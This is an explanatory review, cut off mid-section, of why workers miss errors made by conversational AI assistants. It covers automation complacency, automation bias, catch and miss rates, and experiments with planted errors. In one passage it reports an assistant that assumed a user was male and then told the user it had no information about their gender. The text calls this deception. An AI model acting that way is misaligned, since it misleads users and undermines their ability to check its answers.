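# Why workers stop catching errors made by conversational AI assistants

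## What catching an AI's error involves and how failures are counted

Conversational assistants are AI systems that give information, advice or finished work through dialogue in ordinary language. They are right most of the time, but workers who use them usually remain responsible for their errors, and miss many of them. Psychologists found the same problem decades earlier in pilots and plant operators who supervised automatic equipment, and much of the vocabulary comes from their research. The catch rate is the share of the assistant's errors that the worker detects and corrects, and the miss rate is the remaining share, which goes uncorrected.

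Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to draft a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, finds and fixes two wrong figures, and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads only the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

### The steps of a catch

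Suppose one of the wrong figures is a revenue number from the previous year's column. To keep it out of the finished brief, an analyst has to look at the sentence, notice that something may be wrong, verify the number and correct it. Reporting the error comes after that.

Looking fails when the analyst skims or reads only the opening paragraph. Even an analyst who reads carefully may not notice the old revenue number, because it is a plausible size and its sentence is as fluent as the ones around it. Bigger errors are easier to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts flagged 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

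An AI can also make an error by leaving something out, as when a brief contains no false sentence but fails to mention a pending lawsuit. Omissions are common in the notes that AI scribes draft from recorded medical consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which missing information made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. They also cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

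Verification means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the system that produced it. Opening the filing counts, but asking the assistant whether it is sure or rereading the brief for consistency does not. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About three quarters of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. These are self-reports, and someone who checks some of the time can still leave most outputs unchecked. A check can also miss the error, as when the analyst opens the right filing but compares the wrong line. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers overseeing a coding agent made extra checks on 65 of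 71 hidden defects but fixed only 28.

Correction can fail even when every earlier step has succeeded. An analyst who replaces the revenue number may forget the growth rate that the assistant calculated from it. People can also doubt an output without changing their own work. The experts in *EduPanel* flagged 44% of the planted errors overall but revised only 21% of their own ratings on those items, compared with 17% on items where the AI was right. Some of the unrevised ratings were presumably sound already, so these figures do not measure how often correction failed.

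Reporting an error means telling someone who can act on it beyond the current brief, such as a colleague who uses the same assistant or the team that maintains it. In the catch rate, an error counts as caught once the analyst corrects it, even if the analyst doesn't report it. But if it goes unreported, the next analyst may get the same wrong number.

Few experiments track every step in catching an error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews studies in which people used AI advice and sorts them by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A study that measures only scepticism cannot show how many errors got through.

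### Complacency, bias and reliance

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than the situation calls for, so that people miss its failures or notice them late. Automation bias is relying on the system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when a clerk pays a duplicate invoice that the assistant didn't flag. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, as when an analyst copies the assistant's incorrect revenue figure into a forecast.

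Researchers long studied complacency and bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that these were different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to each. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. Bias appeared in decisions made with imperfect aids and depended on similar attentional processes. The six-minute analyst fits both labels, because leaving the filings closed was too little checking and also let the draft replace the analyst's own search. Automation bias is easier to tell apart from complacency when the person does check, as when someone opens the filing, sees a different number and goes with the draft anyway.

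Reliance is acting on a system's output. Over-reliance is accepting the system's wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting its right ones. Both terms describe what people do, whatever the mental process behind it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the same definitions. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. A person may distrust an assistant and still use its answer to save time. Parasuraman and Riley had already called over-reliance on automation "misuse" in 1997 and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

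Studies count over-reliance differently, and the choice can change the result substantially. For example, suppose a person answers 20 questions alone and then sees wrong advice on every one. Their first answer is right on 12 questions, and they switch to the wrong advice on 6 of those. On the other 8, their first answer is wrong and their final answer matches the advice. If over-reliance means ending up with the system's wrong answer, the rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term only when the person changes a right answer to a wrong one, which here gives 6 out of 12, or 50%.

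*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, likewise counts cases in which people with the AI followed a wrong recommendation and people without it got the answer right. (Participants using the AI caught most of its mistakes, so a low catch rate is not inevitable.) This narrower count measures the damage the advice did, while the broader count measures how many errors got through. Only the broader count is available when a worker asks the AI for a finished brief without first forming an answer of their own.

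### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach the finished work depends on three quantities:

uncaught errors = number of outputs × error rate × miss rate

The formula assumes at most one error per output. When a brief contains two wrong figures, counting figures is better than counting briefs, because an analyst who fixes only one has a catch rate of 50% and still hands over a defective brief.

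In Illustration 1, which uses invented numbers, an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, 10% of them are wrong, and the worker misses 30% of the errors. The worker therefore misses 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 30 errors.

In Illustration 2, which uses invented numbers, a better assistant produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them are wrong, and the worker misses 80% of the errors. The worker therefore misses 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 16 errors.

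The worker has become much worse at checking, yet fewer errors get through. Whether the employer is better off depends on factors this calculation leaves out. If the office produces 2,000 outputs because the assistant is better, 32 errors get through and the gain is gone. If the error rate on some unfamiliar kind of task is 5%, a worker who still misses 80% of errors lets 40 through per thousand outputs. The remaining errors may also be harder to find than the ones the better assistant no longer makes, in which case the miss rate would rise even if the worker checked the same way as before.

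A rising miss rate can even be sensible. Lijo works this out with a simple model in which checking is a search. If an error is present, the chance of not yet having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time that it takes to find one. Let q be the assistant's error rate, R the minutes needed to repair an error found now, and c the minutes that an escaped error costs later. Errors escape at the rate q × e^(−V/κ). One more minute of checking reduces that rate by about 1/κ of its value, and each error found saves c − R minutes. It pays to go on until the extra minute saves exactly a minute, which happens when

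q × e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side is the rate of escaping errors, and the right side does not contain q. So if a worker knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time, the same number of errors gets through however good the assistant is. This holds until the assistant is so good that checking is not worth the time.

With Lijo's example values (κ = 5 minutes, R = 10, c = 600), the escape rate is about 0.85%, or between eight and nine errors per thousand drafts, whether 10% or 2% of drafts are wrong. When 10% are wrong, the worker should check each draft for about twelve minutes and will miss about 8% of the errors. When 2% are wrong, the worker should check each for about four minutes and will miss 42%.

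This helps clarify what "less than the situation calls for" means in the definition of complacency. A high miss rate alone does not establish complacency, because the stakes may not have justified more checking. In Lijo's model, the problem comes from a false belief about the error rate. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time but the worker believes the rate is 1%, the worker checks each draft for less than a minute and misses about 85 errors per thousand drafts, ten times as many as before.

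Real workers do not know the error rate, and learning it takes a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that 352 drafts in a row would have to pass a full check before a worker could be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. The model also assumes that the worker searches steadily and can express the harm from a missed error as a number of minutes, which few office workers can do.

### Why overall accuracy hides the catch rate

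Many studies report how often the person and the AI together reach the right answer. That number can stay the same even when the catch rate falls sharply. The table below gives an invented example in which an insurer's staff check 100 answers from an assistant, 80 right and 20 wrong. They check them once with the answers alone and once with a confident explanation under each answer.

| | Bare answers | With explanations |
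|---|---|---|
| Right answers that staff keep (of 80) | 68 (85%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers that staff correct (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |

The explanations lead staff to accept more outputs, both right and wrong. Staff spoil eight fewer right answers but also correct eight fewer wrong ones, so the bottom row does not change. Right outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, so a small improvement on the right ones can offset a large loss on the wrong ones.

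Real experiments have produced similar results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of AI help for people judging whether statements were true. Some forms helped the most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not make people more accurate overall than they were without help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who used AI explanations to check AI answers worked faster and were no less accurate overall, but they were worse at detecting errors.

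Overall accuracy can also rise without any clear gain in catching errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The overall increase is therefore poor evidence that people are catching the AI's errors, though it may be what matters most to an employer deciding whether to use the assistant.

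A study has to score right and wrong outputs separately and use both scores, because a worker who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects every correct output. The *EduPanel* experts' 44% catch rate is easier to interpret alongside the 10% of correct outputs they also objected to. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, counts both over-reliance on drafts with errors and under-reliance on drafts without them.

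Reliance is harder to score in chat. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most measures of reliance come from systems that output a single label, which a person accepts or rejects. A chat answer may be partly right, and a user may keep its structure, drop one claim and come to accept another over several turns. For open-ended advice, there may be no agreed right answer to score against.

### Why experiments plant errors

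The miss rate in ordinary work is unknown, because an error that a worker misses leaves no trace until someone later runs into it. Researchers therefore plant a known number of errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them before the replies went out.

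Work by human experts is an imperfect standard for finding errors in real AI output, because it contains errors too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. Planting errors is also difficult. When they tried to delete a fact completely from a clinical note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. The errors used in an experiment are therefore a selection, and the catch rate depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

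The high frequency of errors in experiments is another difficulty. Four flawed drafts in 18 is 22%, far above the 2% in Illustration 2. Experimenters need a rate like that, since at 2% a physician would have to read 200 drafts to encounter four errors. But people are more likely to miss rare things than common ones. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers' miss rates fell and their false alarms rose as the items they were looking for became more common. In one of its studies, they missed more than half of the items when these made up 10% of the total. If the same holds for checking an assistant's drafts, experiments with many planted errors overstate how well workers catch errors in their jobs.

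Other features of the laboratory may have the opposite effect, since a participant has no real patient or client to protect and so has less reason to check. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes testing for over-reliance inside organisations, where staff would face their usual workload and stakes. An organisation that plants errors in live work has to remove every one that its staff miss.

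## How reliable automation draws attention away from checking

People who supervise an automated system usually have other work too. That work soon goes wrong if they neglect it, whereas the automated task mostly carries on without them. Their attention therefore shifts to the tasks that still need them, and they check the automated task less often and less carefully. Even someone who is working hard can become complacent in this sense and miss a failure, because their effort is going into other tasks.

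### Monitoring alongside other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves. Over four 30-minute sessions, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed at a constant high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

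Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes of using the automation. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught nearly every failure, whether or not reliability varied.

The single-task result shows that the failures were easy enough to see. Participants missed them when they also had to track a target and manage fuel. It is less certain why varying reliability helped. The bad stretches may have kept reminding participants that the routine could fail, so they kept looking at it. The constant condition also included people whose routine was consistently poor, so the experiment is better evidence about steady automation than about very accurate automation.

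Failures came often in these sessions, and each one that a participant caught was a reminder to keep watching. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used only one failure in a half-hour session, which is closer to the experience of someone whose equipment has worked all day. Among people who were also flying the simulation, fewer caught the failure when it came near the end than near the start.

Expertise gives limited protection. Pilots also missed failures in simulations of this kind, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. In simulations of a future air traffic system, experienced controllers used an aid that pointed out aircraft on conflicting courses. They performed better and had a lower mental workload while the aid was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they were worse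 at detecting one particular conflict than they were without it. This comparison is useful because employers often have to choose between imperfect automation and none.

### Where people look

If attention moves to other tasks, gaze should usually move too. In the air traffic simulations, the radar display held the evidence controllers needed to detect the conflict. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the display less often than those who caught it.

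Automation can also leave things unchecked by drawing attention to itself. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain cases in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden came closer together than the rules allow, even though the automated conflict detection tool had worked as designed. Their eye-tracking research suggests that when controllers spend time examining the potential conflicts the tool presents, they have less time to scan for others themselves. An analyst who carefully follows up every passage that an assistant has marked "uncertain" could likewise have less time to check the unmarked ones.

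Looking in the right place is not always enough to catch a failure. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the automated gauges on the tracking display, so participants looked straight at them while tracking. They still missed failures because their attention was on the tracking. Eye-tracking can therefore show that someone did not check a gauge, but even a long gaze does not prove that they did.

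Young and Stanton explain poor monitoring differently. In *Attention and automation*, they propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when the workload is light, leaving less attention for any task. A supervisor with nothing else to do should monitor well if the problem is attention shifting to competing tasks, but badly if the problem is shrinking capacity. The 1993 experiments favour the first explanation, since detection was best when monitoring was the only task.

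Those sessions lasted half an hour, however, and people get worse at watching for occasional signals the longer they do it. One proposal was that watchers become mindless and stop making an effort. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) assessed this with questionnaires on workload and stress in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, and concluded that watching takes effort that is hard to sustain. Giving a checker no other duties would remove the competition for attention, but it would not make a whole day of checking easy.

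### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they look at every item. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for targets, a task like screening luggage for knives. The searchers missed a much larger share of the targets when few images contained one than when half did.

People searching images for a target have to decide when to give up on each image. After a long run of images without one, giving up early has nearly always been right, so they stop sooner. They may also want stronger evidence before they report a target. Requiring stronger evidence reduces both false alarms and correct detections, which fits the labelling experiments described earlier.

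A more accurate assistant can lower the share of errors that workers catch in two ways. Workers may open fewer of its outputs because other tasks look more urgent, and they may search the outputs they open less thoroughly. Relieving workers of other tasks helps with the first problem but not the second, because errors are still rare.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people take less care with a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's skills, so he knew the right answers. One group of recruiters worked alone. The other three groups received recommendations from an AI and were told how accurate it was: right about 75% of the time for one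 group, about 85% for another, and always for the third.

Recruiters first reviewed four applications without AI, then eight with AI help and feedback on each decision, and then 32 without feedback. The main results come from those 32. Recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20, for more accurate decisions. The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters who worked alone, and leaves out the perfect AI.

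| | No AI | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI by itself | – | 75% | 85% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters with no AI, while those with the better AI spent about as long as those with none. So the weaker AI prompted extra care, and the better AI neither prompted it nor made recruiters hurry. Recruiters in all these groups opened similar numbers of sections in each application, so the extra time seems to have gone on thinking about what they read.

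The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that gave more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on that scale, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis controlled for).

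Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out a larger problem for the idea that these recruiters were not paying attention. If they had accepted every recommendation from the better AI, they would have been right 85% of the time, but they were right only about 74% of the time. For every 100 recommendations, they must have changed at least ten more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance in this group, and paying closer attention would have helped only if it improved their judgement about when to disagree with the AI.

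Experienced recruiters were more willing to depart from the AI's advice. They accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI, but did worse than less experienced colleagues when the AI was perfect. The study does not report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, so it does not show how often either group caught the AI's errors.

Recruiters also read that the better AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had been performing "well" and had made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that people react little to the difference between 75% and 85% accuracy, and that the wording may have made recruiters more careful with the weaker AI. If so, an employer could get some of that extra care by describing a good assistant more modestly. This experiment can't show whether that is true, because the accuracy and the wording changed together.

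### When checking is worth the time

Careful checking takes time from other work, so a worker can have good reason to skip it. A check pays on average when

error probability × chance of detection × loss > cost of checking

As an invented example, suppose an uncaught error takes 500 minutes to fix later, and a five-minute check has a 70% chance of finding an error if there is one. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a check saves 0.02 × 0.70 × 500 = 7 minutes on average, which is more than the five it takes. If 1% are wrong, it saves only 3.5 minutes. The break-even error rate is 5 / (0.70 × 500), or about 1.4%.

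A small improvement in the assistant can therefore change the best policy from checking everything to checking nothing. The next table shows, for 1,000 outputs, the minutes spent on checking and the minutes lost to uncaught errors.

| | 2% wrong, all checked | 1% wrong, none checked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors produced | 20 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 6 | 10 |
| Total cost | 8,000 minutes | 5,000 minutes |

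More errors get through with the better assistant, whose user misses every one, but the total time lost is still lower. Checking everything at the 1% error rate would take 6,500 minutes, which is more time than the worker loses by checking nothing. In Lijo's model, described earlier, the worker can shorten the check gradually as the assistant improves, whereas here a check takes five minutes or doesn't happen.

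Dell'Acqua explains the recruiters' behaviour with a similar model. A recruiter sees the AI's signal, works out how likely the candidate is to be good, and either accepts the likelier answer or makes the effort to investigate, which always reveals the truth. Suppose that effort is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a correct decision. If the AI leaves a 15% chance of error, the recruiter investigates and gets the answer right. If a more precise AI leaves a 5% chance, the recruiter accepts its answer and is wrong one time in twenty.

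In this case the more precise AI leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter chooses sensibly. The recruiter would always investigate with a useless AI and would not need to with a perfect one, so mistakes occur only when the AI is somewhere between the two. The assumption that investigation always reveals the truth is strong, since the real recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort improved decisions without making them perfect, a sufficiently precise AI would lead to better decisions than a useless one.

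Even a worker who does these calculations correctly may check too little, and one reason is that the worker may not bear the whole loss from an error. If an uncaught error loses the employer 500 minutes but the worker only 100, checking saves the worker time on average only when the error rate is above about 7%. At rates between 1.4% and 7%, the employer benefits from a check that the worker has no reason to make.

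An average error rate can also mislead. Suppose 8 of the 10 errors in those 1,000 outputs are in 100 outputs on an unfamiliar subject. The error rate there is 8%, and a check saves 28 minutes on average. In the other 900 outputs, a check saves less than one minute. A worker who checks nothing because the assistant is "99% accurate" skips the 100 checks that were well worth making. Knowing that errors cluster this way only helps a worker who can tell which outputs belong to the risky group.

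### Moray's and Dekker's objections

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, used this kind of reasoning to criticize the monitoring experiments. A person with several displays cannot watch them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. Moray argued that to establish complacency, researchers have to work out how often someone monitoring optimally would look at the automated display and show that people look less often.

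Participants in the 1993 experiments caught 82% of failures when reliability varied, while doing the same two other tasks, so monitoring at that level was clearly possible. It is harder to say whether it was the best use of their attention, because that depends on how much a missed failure matters compared with poor tracking or badly managed fuel.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies the kind of standard Moray asked for. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one task is automated. In the model, the best way to divide attention does not depend on how reliable the automation is. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by this standard, which supports the charge of complacency. But they became more efficient over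 time, which the paper treats as inconsistent with complacency as the explanation. Moray's objection therefore still applies. People with steady automation do miss more failures, but it remains unsettled how much of this is a mistake on their part.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objected to the word "complacency." An investigator finds that a pilot missed a failure, calls the pilot complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. This is circular, since the miss is the only evidence of complacency. The word also makes the problem sound like a fault of character. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about automation complacency and describes "glazed-eyed workers" who fail to see an AI's mistakes. The attention experiments give little reason to picture workers this way, since participants missed the most when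 they were busiest.

Researchers can answer Dekker by measuring checking separately from its result. They can count how often people look at the raw data before anyone knows whether those people caught the failure. This lets researchers identify people who checked properly but still missed the failure, and who were therefore not complacent. Researchers can also predict when complacency will occur. If it comes from competition for attention, it should appear when people have other tasks and disappear when they don't, as it did in 1993.

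This answer works for experiments and for workplaces that record what people looked at, but not for an accident report whose only evidence is the accident. For example, a wrong revenue figure in an analyst's brief cannot alone show whether the analyst never opened the filing or opened it and misread a line.

### Reading an assistant's prose

Most of this research used displays, which people check differently from a conversational assistant's prose. A glance at an engine gauge can be enough to reveal a malfunction, but to find a wrong revenue figure in a draft, the reader has to open the filing, which takes minutes. Counting glances is therefore a poor way to measure checking in office work, and a record of which sources people opened would be better.

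People who monitor a panel of gauges look at each one partly according to where its pointer is and how fast it is moving, so a pointer heading for the limit can draw their attention before it gets there. A paragraph has no similar visual cue that it is becoming less accurate. Some errors show up only when the reader compares two passages. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a chat in which an assistant's answer about health risks assumed that the user was male, and the assistant then told the user that it had no information about their gender. Either message could seem fine by itself, so a reader would notice the deception only if they remembered the first while reading the second.

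Prose is easier to check in one respect, because a draft stays on the screen. A warning light may go out, and a conflict between two aircraft has to be found before they meet, but a worker can return to a draft after finishing something else and can still catch the error if the draft has not been sent.

Competition for attention also works differently when an analyst reads an assistant's draft, because the analyst is already looking at the assistant's work. In the flight simulation, the automated task was separate from the manual ones. With a draft, checking often competes with other things the analyst is doing with the same text, such as following its argument or deciding what to cut. This resembles the experiment with superimposed gauges more than the one with three separate tasks. Separate tasks may again compete for attention when one worker supervises several AI agents at once, since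 the others run unwatched while the worker deals with one.

The near-perfect detection when people had nothing else to do is the result least likely to carry over to conversational AI. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports on an experiment in which 416 people judged an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. Those who worked alone caught 36.7% of the mistakes, even though judging the answers was their only task. Undivided attention is enough when a failure is visible on a gauge, but not when the reader lacks the knowledge to recognise a false statement or has no source to compare it with.

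People in that experiment caught only 20.6% of the mistakes when a second AI helped them. Automation bias may be a better explanation than divided attention of the kind found in 1993, which is unlikely here because the help did not give them another task.

The effect of rarity probably carries over to checking an assistant's answers, because a reader also has to decide when to stop looking for errors. The effect of varying reliability is more doubtful, because participants in the simulation could see for themselves that the routine had started to miss malfunctions. An assistant can be much worse at one subject than another while writing just as fluently about both, so a worker who does not verify the answers gets no reminder that it fails. Kelley and colleagues found that most of the US public already knows that generative AI makes mistakes, but a reader cannot tell from this general knowledge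 which answers contain them.

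## Why people follow wrong advice when contrary evidence is in view

People follow an automated system's wrong advice even when the contrary evidence is on the same screen or a click away, and even when they know that the system makes mistakes. Divided attention can explain why someone never looks at the evidence, but Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives three other possible causes of this automation bias. People may want to save the effort of working out an answer, or they may believe that the machine is better at the task than they are. They may also treat it like a colleague who shares the task and feel less responsible for the result, much as people often work less hard in a group than alone.

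In the earlier example of a brief with last year's revenue number, an analyst who wants to save effort doesn't open the filing. An analyst who thinks the AI is more capable may open the filing, see a different number and decide that the AI must have used a corrected version. An analyst who feels less responsible assumes that the AI has already checked the number. The same wrong number reaches the client each time, so the cause can't be identified from the error rate alone.

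### Pilots and the wrong engine

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had flight crews in a simulated emergency decide which of two engines was more badly damaged and shut it down. Of the crews using an electronic checklist, 75% followed it and shut down the wrong engine. With a paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the right choice was not obvious even without the electronic one.

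Some crews worked from memory instead. Mosier and colleagues concluded that memorised steps and automatic checklists both discourage people from gathering information. This fits the effort explanation better than the other two, because a pilot working from memory has no machine to defer to or share the job with.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. The pilots missed 55% of the problems that the automation failed to handle or announce. When the automation gave a false warning of an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, even though there were no other signs of a fire. Afterwards, 67% remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there.

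Shutting down an engine that may be on fire can be a sensible precaution, so the pilots' unanimous response is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Their false memories are harder to explain as caution. The pilots who had them remembered seeing evidence for the warning, so they did not think they had simply trusted it. Researchers therefore can't rely on people's own reports to find out whether they checked.

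Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that many errors of judgement in electronic cockpits are failures to notice that one indication does not fit the rest. In one example, the pilots of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "–33". In the active mode, this meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit high ground several miles short of the airport. The aircraft did what it was set to do, so this was not a case of wrong advice. But the evidence of the mistake was in the cockpit, and the pilots had to compare the number with the mode to see it.

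### The same events with and without an aid

The 1998 experiment does not show how many of those problems pilots would have missed without automation. Skitka and colleagues addressed this in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. For half of them, an automated aid announced the markers and gauge readings and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were.

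The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 (35%) | 6.0 (100%) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

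Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so their 100% is automatic. On the unannounced events the comparison is fair, and students with the aid missed 41% of them while the others missed 3%. (The researchers counted any response to these events as a catch, even the wrong button, which may be why students without the aid did better on them than on ordinary events.)

The aid improved performance overall. It raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled correctly and lowered it by just over 50 points on those where it failed. At those rates, the benefit would disappear if the aid failed on about 20% of events. This assumes that every event matters equally and that people wouldn't check more carefully if the aid failed more often, though they probably would.

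Students with and without the aid rated the tasks as equally difficult and reported the same effort. The aid also did not make students significantly better at their main task, tracking the target, so there is no sign that they put any effort they saved by leaving events to the aid into tracking.

### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

A student who followed a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by showing people the contrary evidence. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft. The computer displayed an instruction to shut down engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Students read how often each source was right and then chose which engine to shut down. Two similar studies used scenarios about a car with a possible oil problem and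 a nuclear reactor that might be overheating.

Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and –1 for following the gauges. The averages in the three studies were 0.01, –0.01 and 0.04, so students had no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that students in the flight simulation probably had not checked the gauges, because people who saw both sources side by side did not discount the gauges.

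This supports the effort explanation and counts against the idea that people follow wrong advice because they generally believe computers are superior. But the scenarios made the comparison very easy. A pilot or an analyst has to look for the contrary evidence, and usually nobody has told them exactly how reliable each source is.

The car and reactor studies also suggest that people may follow wrong instructions because they prefer to act when in doubt. In both studies, one source called for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong. Students leaned towards the source that called for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and –0.38 when the gauges indicated that one was needed. Automated aids mostly call for action, so this preference may explain part of what looks like deference to a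 machine. It may also have influenced the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning.

Failing to look is also only part of the explanation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers have called this "looking but not seeing." The experiment with superimposed gauges, described earlier, had a similar result.

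### Belief in the aid and shared responsibility

After the flight simulation, students who had the aid filled in a questionnaire. Those who believed it made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt it let them off-load responsibility. Following wrong instructions correlated at 0.59 with belief in the aid and at 0.66 with off-loaded responsibility, which is high for questionnaire answers. But because students answered after the flights, those who had relied on the aid may have been describing their behavior rather than its cause.

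On average, students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at about 81%. They also overestimated how often its instructions were wrong, yet they followed 65% of the wrong ones. Doubt seemed to help somewhat, since students who gave higher estimates of the share of wrong instructions followed fewer wrong ones (a correlation of –0.44). Skitka's text describes this result the other way round, as if students with more confidence in the aid made fewer errors, but the questionnaire measured how often students thought the aid failed.

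If sharing a task with a machine makes people feel less responsible, making them answerable for their performance should reduce errors. Mosier and colleagues tried this with pilots in 1998 and found no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of the experiment were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but that could be because careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

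Skitka also found that two-person crews in the flight simulation did not make significantly fewer errors than students working alone. Perhaps each partner left some of the checking to the other, as the responsibility explanation predicts. However, the second student also had arithmetic problems to do, so was not checking full time.

Effort therefore has better experimental support than the other two causes, belief and responsibility. The evidence for those two comes mainly from self-reports, and the one direct attempt to change pilots' accountability did not change their performance.

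### When a missing mark counts as evidence

In medicine, the contrary evidence may be in the image the clinician is examining. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that may contain cancer, and the human reader decides whether to call the patient back for tests. In one experiment, readers without the software detected 46% of the cancers it failed to mark, while readers with the software detected 21%.

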